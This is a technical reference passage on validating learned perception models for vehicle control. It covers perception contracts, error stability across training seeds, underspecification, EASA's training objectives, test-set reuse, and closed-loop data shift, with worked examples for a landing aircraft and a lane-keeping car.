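A landing aircraft has to reach its target before touchdown, whereas stability only means that it gets there eventually. Outside the target set, Li and colleagues require the Lyapunov function to fall by at least 0.001 per second. If the aircraft starts 5 m from the planned path with the correct orientation, the function starts at 12.5 and has to fall to 6.48. At that minimum rate, this would take about 6,000 seconds, but the whole approach lasts only 230 seconds.

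The aircraft probably converges much faster than that, but the proof does not show this. Developers could require a faster fall, which would leave a smaller ODD, or use the shrinking boxes from the earlier analysis, which do set a deadline.

#### A simple aircraft in a simple environment

The aircraft model assumes that there is no wind and that the aircraft takes on the commanded speed and rate of turn immediately. Adding gusts would require the Lyapunov function to fall for every gust as well as every estimate, which could shrink the ODD considerably.

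Each version of the environment has only two parameters. A wet runway, a dirty lens or another aircraft on the runway could change the image, and the contract covers these conditions only if the samples include them. Adding parameters does not increase the number of samples that Hoeffding's inequality requires, but it does increase the number needed to locate bad conditions, for the same reason that it makes bin counting harder.

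The method also needs a workable Lyapunov function. Leeman and colleagues say existing approaches with guarantees, including Lyapunov-based control, are mainly limited to linear, low-dimensional settings or to designs that separate estimation from control. The landing system is nonlinear and has six state variables, but it separates estimation from control.

### Contracts that the controller can use

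A contract starts from the true state, which a vehicle in operation does not know. Sun and colleagues' inverse contracts start from the estimate and return a set of possible true values, so a controller can use them directly. Sun and colleagues tested this on a real drone that had to find a landing pad by camera and switch off its motors within a box 10 cm wide, 10 cm long and 5 cm high. Most of the perception error arose because the camera and the system tracking the drone were not synchronised.

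The drone landed only if the set of possible pad positions fitted inside a box of that size. Otherwise it flew to the edge of the set and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a version that treated every estimate as correct failed in nine. With 95% confidence, ten successes rule out only failure rates above about 26%, but the contrast with the other version is convincing. The method does not guarantee that a new measurement will be better than the last, so the drone could in principle keep measuring and never land.

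The learned sets depended heavily on the conditions in the training data. When the researchers increased the camera's buffer from one image to five, the images lagged further behind the drone's movement, and the share of true positions outside the sets rose from 0.19% to 11.05%. The lower figure is uncertain, because the paper reports roughly 300 measurements per setting, and a single miss in 300 would be 0.33%. The increase is still clear, and it came from a software setting that a list of weather and light conditions would not include. The cruise-control method of Miao and colleagues also relies on inverse contracts.

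### A smaller ODD instead of a refusal

With a smaller ODD, an operator could use the landing system in some conditions while its developers work on the others. Pilots could fly the approach by hand when the sun's angle causes glare. The developers would also know which images to collect next. From a single failure rate for the whole ODD, they could not tell whether glare, darkness or the starting height caused the failures.

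Narrowing the ODD works only if the operator can tell when conditions are outside it. The operator can calculate the sun's angle relative to the runway from the time, the location and the runway's direction, and can measure brightness with a light meter. A limit on snow cover is harder to enforce unless somebody inspects the runway or a separate sensor measures the snow.

The remaining ODD also has to be large enough to be useful. As published, DaReLPC stops only when it finds a valid contract, so it can keep shrinking the range of environments towards the single nominal one. A landing system proved stable at only one light level would be useless. Developers should therefore decide before the first round which conditions the system must handle, and reject or retrain the model if the algorithm removes any of them.

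## Checking that error estimates hold across training runs

An error bound or a perception contract describes one trained network, but developers regularly retrain perception models to add data or correct faults. Each run starts from random weights and processes the training images in a random order, so even a second run on the same data produces a different network. Error stability is the degree to which the error estimates stay the same when developers train the model again, train it for longer or give it new data.

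Reproducibility differs from stability across training runs. A run is reproducible if repeating it gives the same network. Developers can fix the seed, the number that determines the random choices, but graphics processors can still add small random variations. In *Investigating the Impact of Randomness on Reproducibility in Computer Vision* (2024), training runs on mammograms took at most 16% longer with these variations switched off. Reproducibility helps with audits and with finding faults, but a perfectly reproducible run can still use a seed that happens to give unusually good results.

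### Three comparisons

Developers can compare checkpoints within one run, repeated runs, or successive models trained on a growing data set. In each case they should store the model's error on every test image. They can then calculate the error for any slice of the ODD, such as night rain, and see which images have the largest errors.

#### Checkpoints within one run

A checkpoint is a copy of the network that developers save during training. They keep the data, the seed and the test images fixed, and record the average and tail error in each slice at regular intervals.

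If the average error levels off but the tail error in night rain keeps moving between 0.2 and 0.3 m, the reported tail error depends on when training stops. Lowering the learning rate towards the end may steady it. If the error keeps falling on the training images but rises on held-out images, the network has started to overfit. Agreement between checkpoints from one run is weak evidence of stability across runs, because those checkpoints all developed from the same starting weights.

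#### Repeated runs

Developers measure the effect of the seed by changing only the seed and keeping the data, settings, software, hardware and stopping rule fixed. They measure the effect of the data by keeping the seed fixed and resampling the training set. They should resample whole drives, because neighbouring frames are so similar that removing one changes little. If the error in night rain jumps when a single drive is left out, the model depends on that drive, and the developers need more drives like it.

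*Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter* (2022) separates three sources of randomness in a passenger-counting network: the choice of training data, the initial weights, and the random steps during training. With some fixed seeds, no choice of data produced an acceptable model. More training data greatly improved the chance of success, and leaving out one randomly chosen group of data reduced it.

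Developers can also compare the networks' outputs directly, because two networks with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different images. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) treats each trained network as a random draw from those the training procedure can produce, and applies a statistical test to the networks' outputs.

#### Successive models on growing data

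To test the effect of adding data, developers keep the training procedure and test images fixed while the training set grows. They record the change in error on each slice of the test images, and list the images on which the new model exceeds the error budget but the old one did not. If they double the training set by adding only sunny drives, night rain's share of it falls by half, and the error in night rain may rise even though they removed no night-rain images.

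Developers need several training runs on each version of the data to measure the effect of new images, because the difference between one old model and one new model also includes the effect of the random seed. If the new images come from the car's own driving, the old model has also influenced which situations they show.

### Why a stable average is weak evidence

Suppose the lane model exceeds its error budget in 1 frame in 1,000. A test set of 10,000 independent frames then contains about 10 such frames, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the estimated rate typically varies by chance by about a third of the true rate. Reducing that variation to a tenth of the true rate takes about 100,000 independent frames.

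The average error is far more precise. If the error has a mean of 0.04 m and a standard deviation of 0.03 m, the average over 10,000 frames has a standard deviation of only 0.0003 m, less than 1% of the mean. But the average barely changes when large errors become more common. If a second run has 20 breaches instead of 10, and each extra breach replaces a typical 0.04 m error with one of 0.35 m, the average rises by 0.0003 m, which is no more than it varies by chance.

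The average can hide differences in one slice in the same way. In this invented example, developers train the lane model with five seeds, and night rain makes up 2% of driving. The tail limit is an upper confidence limit on the 99th percentile of the error, the value that the error stays below on 99% of images.

| Seed | Mean error, all conditions | Mean error, night rain | Tail limit, dry day | Tail limit, night rain |
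|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 m | 0.055 m | 0.12 m | 0.19 m |
| 2 | 0.041 m | 0.063 m | 0.13 m | 0.22 m |
| 3 | 0.039 m | 0.097 m | 0.12 m | 0.34 m |
| 4 | 0.040 m | 0.057 m | 0.12 m | 0.20 m |
| 5 | 0.041 m | 0.074 m | 0.13 m | 0.26 m |

The overall means differ by at most 2 mm. Seed 3 has the lowest mean, so developers who choose by average error would release the only network whose tail limit exceeds the budget of 0.30 m. Its mean error in night rain is 0.042 m higher than that of seed 1, but night rain makes up only 2% of driving, so this adds just 0.8 mm to the overall mean.

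### A criterion for error stability

The following criterion is this reference's own proposal, not an established standard. Before training, the developers fix the number of runs, the important slices of the ODD, and a fraction f. For each run and slice, they calculate an upper confidence limit U on the tail error. The model passes if, in every slice,

highest U − lowest U ≤ f · (error budget − highest U)

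The bracketed term is the error budget left in the worst run. With f = 1/4, another run would use up the budget only if its error exceeded the worst run's by at least four times the observed range.

On dry days, the five seeds have a range of 0.01 m and a remaining budget of 0.17 m. The range is less than a quarter of the remaining budget, which is about 0.04 m, so the model passes. In night rain it fails because seed 3 leaves no budget. It would also fail without seed 3, since the other four seeds have a range of 0.07 m and a quarter of their remaining budget is only 0.01 m.

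The developers can calculate U by testing each network on 1,000 independent images from the slice and taking the fifth-largest error. On average, ten errors lie above the true 99th percentile, and the chance that fewer than five do is about 3%. The fifth-largest error is therefore an upper limit on that percentile with about 97% confidence. If the errors in night rain roughly follow a normal distribution, random sampling shifts this limit by 0.01 to 0.02 m, far less than the range of 0.15 m in the table.

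The criterion uses an upper limit because comparing seeds does not measure the uncertainty from the choice of test images. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, makes this point about its repeated runs, which all use the same test items even though the choice of items is the main source of uncertainty in the scores.

A real lane keeper needs a stricter percentile than the 99th, and a limit on the 99.9th requires 10,000 independent images per slice. Five runs and 36 slices also produce 180 limits. To be 95% confident that they all hold at once, the developers would have to use the largest of the 1,000 errors in each slice instead of the fifth-largest.

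Five runs is also a small sample. If the runs are independent, the chance that a sixth is worse than all five is 1 in 6, and it takes 19 runs to reduce that chance to 1 in 20. The standard deviation estimated from so few runs is uncertain too. If the results follow a normal distribution, the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is 2.9 times the estimate with five runs and 6.3 times with three.

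Similar averages from a few training runs do not show that two models are equivalent. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared two versions of an image classifier with three seeds each. Their mean accuracies differed by 0.03 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.8 to +1.7 points.

### Underspecification

Networks trained with different random seeds can make different errors in night rain because the training data allow more than one solution. In most images of a motorway, the painted line runs parallel to the edge of the road, so a network can learn to estimate the car's position from either and fit the data about equally well. In night rain, reflections may hide the paint but not the edge, and the two solutions then give different estimates. Researchers call this underspecification, and random choices in training determine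 which solution the network learns.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of b − 1/D, where b is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. Early case numbers determine only this difference. For example, b = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and b = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But in the standard model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values and under 5% with the second.

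Their main vision experiment used 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, average accuracy was 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would do well on the altered ones.

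More training data did not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network first trained on 300 million images. The standard deviation of their accuracy was again 0.1 points on ordinary images, but it reached 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

The same study trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Performance varied more between copies on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new-camera test set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard one, but the difference in variation remained significant after the researchers allowed for the smaller size. A car manufacturer that changes its camera supplier could face the same problem.

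Small slices of the test data can look unstable by chance. D'Amour and colleagues checked for this in a classifier of skin conditions whose accuracy varied more between training runs for some skin types than overall. They shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images many times and measured how much accuracy on these random groups varied between runs. For one skin type, 29% of the shuffled groups varied at least as much as the real one, so chance could explain the result. For another, only 3% did. Developers could shuffle the "night rain" labels in the same way, although accuracy in night rain may also vary more because the condition is harder.

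*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found a similar effect in a speech recognition model trained with six random seeds. Word error rates differed across seeds by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in the training data and by 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The standard deviation of accuracy across the networks was 0.057 percentage points. They then used a verification program to try to prove, for each of 100 images, that no small change to the pixels could alter a network's answer. For one limit on the size of the change, the program succeeded on 54% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the networks.

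Part of that contrast comes from the method, because Le and Cao stopped each run when it reached a fixed test accuracy, which made the accuracies similar by design. The verifier was also limited to five minutes per image, so a missing proof does not mean that a harmful change exists. Still, developers who want to use such proofs in a safety case may have to repeat them after every retraining.

### Seed variance in detection and driving models

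An object detector's average score can vary very little between training runs. *Order Matters* (2026) trained four detectors with three seeds each on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Their average precision, a standard score out of 100, was between about 48 and 53, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.06 to 0.15.

Scores can vary more between training runs when there is little training data. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a detector to eight small data sets, also with three seeds. The standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean score and ranged from 12% to 43%. On pictures of lacrosse games, the three scores were 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2. A rare slice of a large driving data set may behave more like these small data sets than like COCO, which is another reason to measure stability slice by slice.

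The performance of early driving networks varied greatly between training runs. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) trained one network 12 times and reported 42% variation in its success rate in dense traffic. Starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet reduced the variation from 23% to 4% on empty roads, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. For the same kind of network, *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020) reported that the best of five seeds gave twice the success rate of the worst. Giving the driving network a simplified picture of the scene, with objects sorted into categories, reduced the relative spread about tenfold.

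Newer systems are much more consistent across training runs on average. *CLOVER* (2026) retrained a planner with three seeds, and its NAVSIM score changed by less than 0.1 points. *MOVER* (2026) tested three seeds in closed-loop simulation and completed 198, 195 and 200 of 220 routes. These counts vary less than chance would cause if each route had an independent 90% probability of success.

There is much less evidence on rare errors. *MOVER* reports that the model trained with the first seed hit another vehicle on 9 of the 220 routes, but gives no collision counts for the other two seeds. On recorded drives, the new model's plans led to 18 collisions in 15,357 checks, compared with 29 for a separately trained control. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14), and *MOVER* notes that the evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests because neighbouring observations are not independent.

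Three or four runs are also too few for some common statistical tests. With three pairs of runs, a two-sided sign test cannot give a p-value below 0.25, even if the new model does better in every pair. Getting below 0.05 requires at least six pairs. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) notes the same limitation for its four runs.

### Algorithmic stability and generalisation

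Learning theory has its own definition of stability, which Bousquet and Elisseeff developed in 2002. A training algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing any one training example changes the trained model's loss on any input by at most β. The loss is the measure of error that training minimises.

This property limits the generalisation gap. Suppose developers train a model on n independent examples, then draw a new example from the same distribution. The model's expected loss on the new example is its test error. The developers then replace one of the training examples with the new one and train again. The second model has trained on the new example, so its expected loss on that example equals the training error. The two training sets differ by only one example, so the models' losses on the new example differ by at most β. On average, the test error therefore exceeds the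 training error by at most β.

For example, developers could correct a constant offset in the camera's mounting by averaging 10,000 measurements, all within a range of 0.5 m. Replacing one measurement changes the average by at most 0.5/10,000 m, or 0.05 mm, so β is 0.05 mm.

Nobody can measure β directly for a large neural network, because the definition covers every possible training set, every replacement of a training example and every input. Retraining without some of the drives tests only a sample of the possible changes. The bound also applies only to new examples from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover a new camera or weather missing from that data.

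Developers cannot rely on simple measures of the network's weights instead. Galibert and colleagues warn that some measures based on weight size correlate negatively with generalisation.

### EASA's objectives for training

Four objectives in EASA's guidance relate to error stability. One of them, LM-05, is for applicants to document the training results, including changes in loss and error during training and the model's performance on the validation data. Developers need these records to compare checkpoints.

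For supervised learning, EASA's LM-07-SL requires applicants to consider the trade-off between bias and variance when they choose a family of models, and to show that the training process is reproducible. Bias is the error that remains because the models are too simple, and variance is how much the result depends on the particular training data. EASA suggests estimating both with held-out data or by resampling. Applicants may choose a simpler family with more bias if it is accurate enough, since it may generalise better.

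Under LM-08, the selected model's bias and variance must meet the applicant's requirements. EASA measures them as the mean and variance of the error on the training data. These measures would probably miss the problem in night rain, because a large network can fit its training images closely in every run while the runs still differ on new images.

LM-11 is the requirement closest to error stability. Applicants must analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, and the analysis can include the effects of replaced data points, noise, labelling errors, random initial weights and different training settings. Developers could meet this requirement with the seed and resampling tests described above.

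EASA sets no numerical limits for any of these. Under LM-02, applicants define the acceptable levels themselves, so they could propose the criterion above with their own values for f and the number of runs. EASA does not currently accept models that keep learning during operation, so developers can test each new version before anybody uses it.

The objectives are guidance, but EASA has begun to write rules. Its notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

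### Choosing the best run and reusing the test set

If the one network that developers release passes a test with enough new, independent images from night rain, that test remains valid even if other seeds did worse. But the worse results show that the training procedure does not reliably produce a good network, so the next version will need the same thorough test.

Choosing the network with the fewest breaches on a test set can also bias the estimate of its breach rate. Suppose 20 networks all have a true breach rate of 1 in 1,000, and their breaches occur independently. On 10,000 images, each network has about 10 breaches on average, but the best of the 20 typically has about 5. Developers who report the best network's rate on those images therefore underestimate its true rate by about half.

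A network that scores well on one test set because of its random seed may not score well on new images. Le and Cao cite 2023 work by Jordan in which the networks that did best on one test set did no better than the others, on average, on a second, with a correlation of 3.1%. For their own robustness proofs, Le and Cao found much higher correlations on handwritten digits, but a correlation as low as 31% on images of frost on Mars. Each half of their test set had only 50 images, which may partly explain the low correlation.

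Developers can easily find such differences if they try enough seeds. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tried up to 10,000 seeds on a small image data set. Le and Cao report that with 50 seeds on ImageNet, the best and worst accuracies differed by 0.5 points, which researchers would normally consider a meaningful improvement.

Repeated use of one test set can make an error estimate misleadingly stable in the same way. After each test, the developers change the model and keep the change only if the result stays good. Because of this selection, successive versions may each have about 5 breaches on the same 10,000 images, but would still have about 10 on 10,000 new images.

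Repeating training with new seeds does not reveal that scores are inflated by using test labels to choose when to stop training. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) studied 12 models that detect unusual graphs (networks of connected points). Choosing the stopping point this way raised every model's score by at least 2 points over two other selection rules, and the average gain was nearly the same for every seed. Reporting the best of three seeds instead of their mean added 2.6 points to the scores from the final checkpoint.

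EASA warns that developers may need a new test set after changing the model in response to poor results. They can delay the need for one by making all their choices, including the seed, on validation data and having a separate team hold the final test set and record every use.

That team can also limit what it reveals by answering only "pass" or "fail". Twenty rounds of testing then have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of answers, so a fixed development plan can lead to at most that many final models. Allowing for all of them in Hoeffding's formula raises the number of images needed for a tolerance of 0.01 at 99.9% confidence from 34,500 to about 104,000. This calculation no longer applies if the developers see the images that failed.

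### Keeping successive models similar

Developers can also make stability part of training. In *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences* (2024), Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues train a series of models on a growing dataset and minimise the total change between consecutive models. Each model's loss may exceed the lowest achievable loss on its data by at most a chosen percentage. Across several kinds of model and task, a 2% reduction in predictive power improved stability by 30% on average.

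The result depends on how developers measure change. Bertsimas and colleagues let them measure the distance between models by comparing weights, the importance of inputs, or predictions. Comparing predictions is most useful for the lane model, because two networks with very different weights can give the same estimates. Developers could also count images from important slices more heavily.

The limit on the loss does not prevent large errors in rare conditions. If the lane model's best mean error is 0.040 m, a tolerance of 2% allows 0.0408 m. That extra 0.0008 m is as much as seed 3's poor performance in night rain adds to the mean, so the developers would need a separate limit for each slice. A method that discourages change can also preserve an old mistake, such as a bias that the new data would have corrected.

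### Agreement between runs is not correctness

The model that always places the car in the lane centre is perfectly stable across seeds and training data, and useless for steering.

Label errors can go unnoticed even when error estimates agree across training runs. Suppose the developers determine the car's true position with a satellite receiver, but the software places the antenna 0.15 m too far left on the car. The model learns this offset in every run, and the test labels contain it too, so the measured errors are small and stable even though the offset uses half of the 0.30 m error budget. Only a separate measurement of the car's position, perhaps with a tape measure while it is parked, would reveal the mistake.

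A flawed split between training and test data can also bias the error estimate in every run. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) trained two driving models, each with three seeds on a data set's original split and three on a geographic split. For both models, every run on the original split scored higher than every run on the geographic split. For one model, the difference averaged 6.9 points at places where the training data included a drive and 0.7 points elsewhere. EASA requires that the training and test sets share no data points, but sets containing different drives past the same junction could meet that requirement. For road video, developers should also separate the sets by place.

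If estimates for the same image by networks from two training runs differ by more than 0.60 m, at least one has an error above 0.30 m, whatever the true position is. Developers can therefore search unlabelled recordings for large disagreements and label those images first. This search will not find errors that all the networks share.

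## Testing the model while its own outputs steer

Most test images were recorded while a human or an older model drove. Once a new model steers, its errors affect which images the camera records next. This change in the data, called closed-loop shift, can turn a small error on the test set into a large one on the road.

### How a small error grows

Suppose a human driver recorded all the training and test images for the lane-keeping car while staying within 0.15 m of the lane centre. Within that range, the model estimates the car's position as 0.10 m too far right, well within the error budget of 0.30 m. Beyond 0.15 m to the left, the images are unlike those used in training, and the error grows by 2 cm for each additional centimetre of deviation. A steady wind then pushes the car left by 0.05 m per step.

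| Step | Deviation to the left | Size of the perception error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 m | 0.10 m |
| 2 | 0.15 m | 0.10 m |
| 3 | 0.18 m | 0.15 m |
| 4 | 0.21 m | 0.23 m |
| 5 | 0.27 m | 0.34 m |
| 6 | 0.35 m | 0.51 m |
| 7 | 0.48 m | 0.76 m |

The car leaves its permitted range after 0.7 seconds, although the model's error was at most 0.10 m on every test image. If the error had stayed at 0.10 m, the car would have come close to 0.20 m off centre but not passed it. Training images from up to 0.20 m off centre could therefore have prevented the failure, provided that the error stayed at 0.10 m at those positions too.

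### A drone and a car that left their training data

In *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, Dean and Recht (2020) produced this kind of failure in simulation. Their drone and car used a fixed linear controller that treated every estimate as correct, so the experiments tested perception. The main perception method estimated a position by averaging the known positions of similar-looking training images. The researchers collected about 2,000 training images for each vehicle by moving it in circles, with a radius of about 40 m for the drone and 22 m for the car.

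The drone followed an ellipse close to the training circles without trouble. On a narrower ellipse, which passed up to 3 m inside the smallest circle, its errors grew until it left the region with training images and became unstable. Its estimates briefly became accurate again, but the drone did not recover. Comparing the planned route with the training positions would have given some warning.

That comparison would not have helped with the car, because its route stayed among well-sampled positions. The image from its dashboard camera also depends on its heading, which the training data did not sample densely. Errors pushed the car off its route until it left the region with training images and became unstable. The car completed the same route when it used SLAM, a perception method that adds new images to its map during the drive.

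Dean and Recht also show that a low average error cannot rule out instability. They construct a system that drifts away from its target unless the controller corrects it. Within a certain range, perception is perfect except at one position, where the estimate is zero. Outside the range, the estimate is always zero. The average error within the range is zero because a single point has no width. But if a route passes through that point, the controller can miss a correction, and the system then leaves the range and never returns.

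They therefore bound the error at every point in a region, which takes far more data than bounding the average. They compare the learned model with perfect perception by the worst-case cost of following a route, which includes tracking error and control effort. With T training images spread evenly over the region, their bound on the extra cost shrinks in proportion to

(1/T)^(1/(p+4))

apart from a logarithmic factor. Here p is the number of measured quantities that determine the image, such as the drone's two position coordinates. Halving the bound takes 2^(p+4) times as many images, which is 64 times as many for p = 2 and 1,024 times as many for p = 6. Reducing it to a tenth takes a million times as many even for p = 2. This is an upper limit, so the real cost may fall faster. The bound also grows with the noise in the training labels and the loop's sensitivity to perception errors.

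### Collecting data with the current model

Developers can reduce closed-loop shift by letting the current model drive and recording images along the way. They measure the car's true position for each image, add the images to the training set and retrain. They then let the new model drive and measure its error on the new images before training on any of them. Testing it only on images from the previous model's drives is not enough, because the new model may take the car to different places.

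Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, is the best-known method of this kind. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced it for policies that imitate an expert and turn observations directly into commands. The expert drives in the first round. In each later round, the latest policy drives, the expert labels every situation with the correct command, and a new policy trains on the data from all rounds so far. After the last round, the developers keep the policy that performs best on validation data. For a perception model, an independent measurement of the car's position can replace the expert's labels.

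DAgger addresses compounding mistakes. A policy that errs with probability ε per step on the expert's data can make up to T²ε mistakes on average in a run of T steps, because one early mistake may lead to unfamiliar situations for the rest of the run. For ε = 0.0001 and a minute of driving at ten steps a second, that limit is 36 mistakes, compared with 0.06 if mistakes didn't compound. DAgger's bound can grow in proportion to T instead of T², provided that some policy does well on all the collected data and the expert could recover quickly from a mistake.

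Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of data per round, the kart no longer fell off.

DAgger is still in use. *GN0* (2026) describes a navigation model trained on 284,000 closed-loop samples collected with it. The training also updated the model's vision encoder. Developers can also train the controller to cope with perception errors. In *FalconGym* (2025), the training data for a drone's controller included perception errors between the 10th and 90th percentiles, estimated from 500 simulated runs. This range leaves out a fifth of the errors, including the largest ones.

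### When retraining no longer changes the data

Each new model produces new data, on which the next model is trained. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this cycle for predictions that influence their own outcomes. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model performatively stable if, on the data it produces, no other model has a lower average loss. Retraining then returns the same model, and the data distribution stops changing.

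Repeated retraining converges to such a point if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly a change in the model affects the data, γ how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the loss. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the assumptions fails. One assumption is that the loss is strongly convex, or bowl-shaped, which is not generally true for neural networks.

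A stable point can be the worst possible model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the model is a single number θ, the data are z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. If β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. Starting from 1, θ falls to 0.75, then 0.56, and approaches the stable point at 0. The loss on the model's own data is −0.25·θ², so it rises from −0.25 to −0.14, then −0.08, and approaches 0, its highest possible value. Each round reduces the loss on the old data but increases it on the data that the new model produces.

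Unlike in the bank's case, the car's true position in a given image does not depend on the model's estimate, so a perception model that is accurate everywhere is also stable. But a model can be stable and still make large errors. If the network is too small to recognise worn paint in low sun, it may be off by 0.35 m there after every round, even though the data no longer change. Once a model is stable, developers can expect little improvement from further rounds of the same kind, but they still have to measure its error.

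A conformal error bound can also become invalid when the model changes, because the car may drive differently under the new model. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) recalibrates the bound under each new policy and adds a margin for the next change. For example, if a policy change of 0.02 m per step can increase the error by at most 0.06 m, a bound of 0.12 m becomes 0.18 m. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) takes a similar approach. For a retrained perception model, the margin would have to cover changes in both the estimates and the car's path. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that some other iterative methods have only a proof of convergence, with no guarantee of coverage after each update.

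### Recent closed-loop experiments

Only one of four closed-loop studies from 2026 tests a learned perception model. In *Estimate, Don't Imitate*, Shcherba, Abel and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate the positions and movements of objects from camera images, and passed the estimates to robot controllers that they had trained earlier and kept fixed. They found that the lowest estimation error does not necessarily give the best control. In a task where the robot balances two balls on a tray, they gradually shifted the training towards reducing the errors that change the controller's commands, which raised the success rate from 29% to 64%. A real robot arm with a learned estimator succeeded 76% of the time.

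#### A policy that looked robust in open loop

Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, tested control policies with artificial position errors instead of a perception model. The policies learned to handle objects from 200 human demonstrations per task, with random noise added to the object's position. Because demonstrators steer towards the object, the position of the robot's arm also indicates where the object is. The policies learned to rely on the arm's position and discount the noisy reading. On a task with a can, diffusion policies trained with 12 mm of noise responded to a change in the reading a quarter as strongly as policies trained without noise. With 24 mm of noise, the response fell to 9%.

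In open loop, this looks like robustness to perception errors. But in closed loop, the arm's position results from the policy's own earlier commands, so it is no longer independent evidence of where the object is. When the reading had a constant 10 mm offset, all 15 policies that passed Malili's checks shifted their aim by more than their open-loop sensitivity predicted.

Policies trained with noise performed worse even when the readings were perfect. On the can task, diffusion policies trained without noise always succeeded, while those trained with 6, 12 and 24 mm of noise succeeded 88%, 65% and 22% of the time. The policies that looked most robust in open loop therefore failed most often in closed loop. Malili noticed this relation after the first tests, then confirmed it with predictions made in advance for two new noise levels. The amount of training noise predicted success as well as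 sensitivity did, so the experiment does not show that low sensitivity caused the failures. The relation was also weak for a simpler type of network.

#### An offline-trained network in a control loop

In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) tested a learned controller component in an experiment with no perception model. A conventional controller kept a simulated oscillator on a small back-and-forth movement, and a neural network learned from 150 samples to compensate for what the controller missed. Lippi then froze the network and commanded a much larger movement. The system diverged in 64 of 100 runs, although the network's mean squared error on the original data was only 0.0001.

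Lippi distinguishes three errors. The identification error arises during training, because noise affects the data and the controller's commands together. The action error arises when the deployed network changes the states the system visits. The tracking error is the remaining difference between actual and desired movement.

Lippi attributes the divergence to the action error, but the experiment also changed the task. A cubic force that had little effect in the small training movement became important in the larger one, so some of the failures may have come from the new task rather than the network's own influence. In the 36 runs that stayed stable, the frozen network tracked the movement better than the conventional controller alone, with a mean squared error of 0.12 compared with 0.20. A network that kept learning during operation reduced the error to 0.004.

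#### 1,152 trials of a stunt controller

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) also tested a controller without perception. The controller performs a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins 180 degrees and drives on forwards. Its developers had reported 90.11% success on dry asphalt from a single starting condition.

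The new tests consisted of 1,152 trials in CARLA, one for each combination of four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the manoeuvre, four reverse speeds, three steering thresholds, day or night, and three follow-up times. A trial passed if the car turned by 170 to 190 degrees and had stopped spinning and sliding by the end. Only 215 trials (18.7%) met the turning condition, and 195 (16.9%) met both.

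Reverse speed and steering threshold are part of the controller's schedule, and many trials used values its developers had not chosen, so the 83% failure rate does not predict how often the controller would fail on the road. Six of the twelve combinations of these settings never passed, while the best passed 56.2% of the time. All 288 trials with the shortest wait failed, probably because the simulated car was still settling on its suspension. Excluding them raises the pass rate to 22.6%, still far below 90.11%.

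The choice of score also mattered. One combination of settings ranked best on the simulator's built-in score, with 54.2% success, but that score included turning after the manoeuvre had ended. No trial with those settings passed the stricter test.

### From replay to supervised operation

A sensible test sequence starts with recorded images and moves to real driving only when the cheaper and safer tests give good results. Replay, in which the model processes recorded images without steering, measures perception error on real images but cannot show how the model's mistakes affect later images. Running the model in the background while a human drives has the same limitation.

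Replaying recorded data is best for comparing similar models. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* cites work by Waymo in which open-loop error correlated with closed-loop failures within one family of networks but not across families. Of the eight planners the paper itself compared, the one with the best collision score on recorded scenes came fifth in closed-loop simulation, largely because it drove too slowly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with road users who react to the car.

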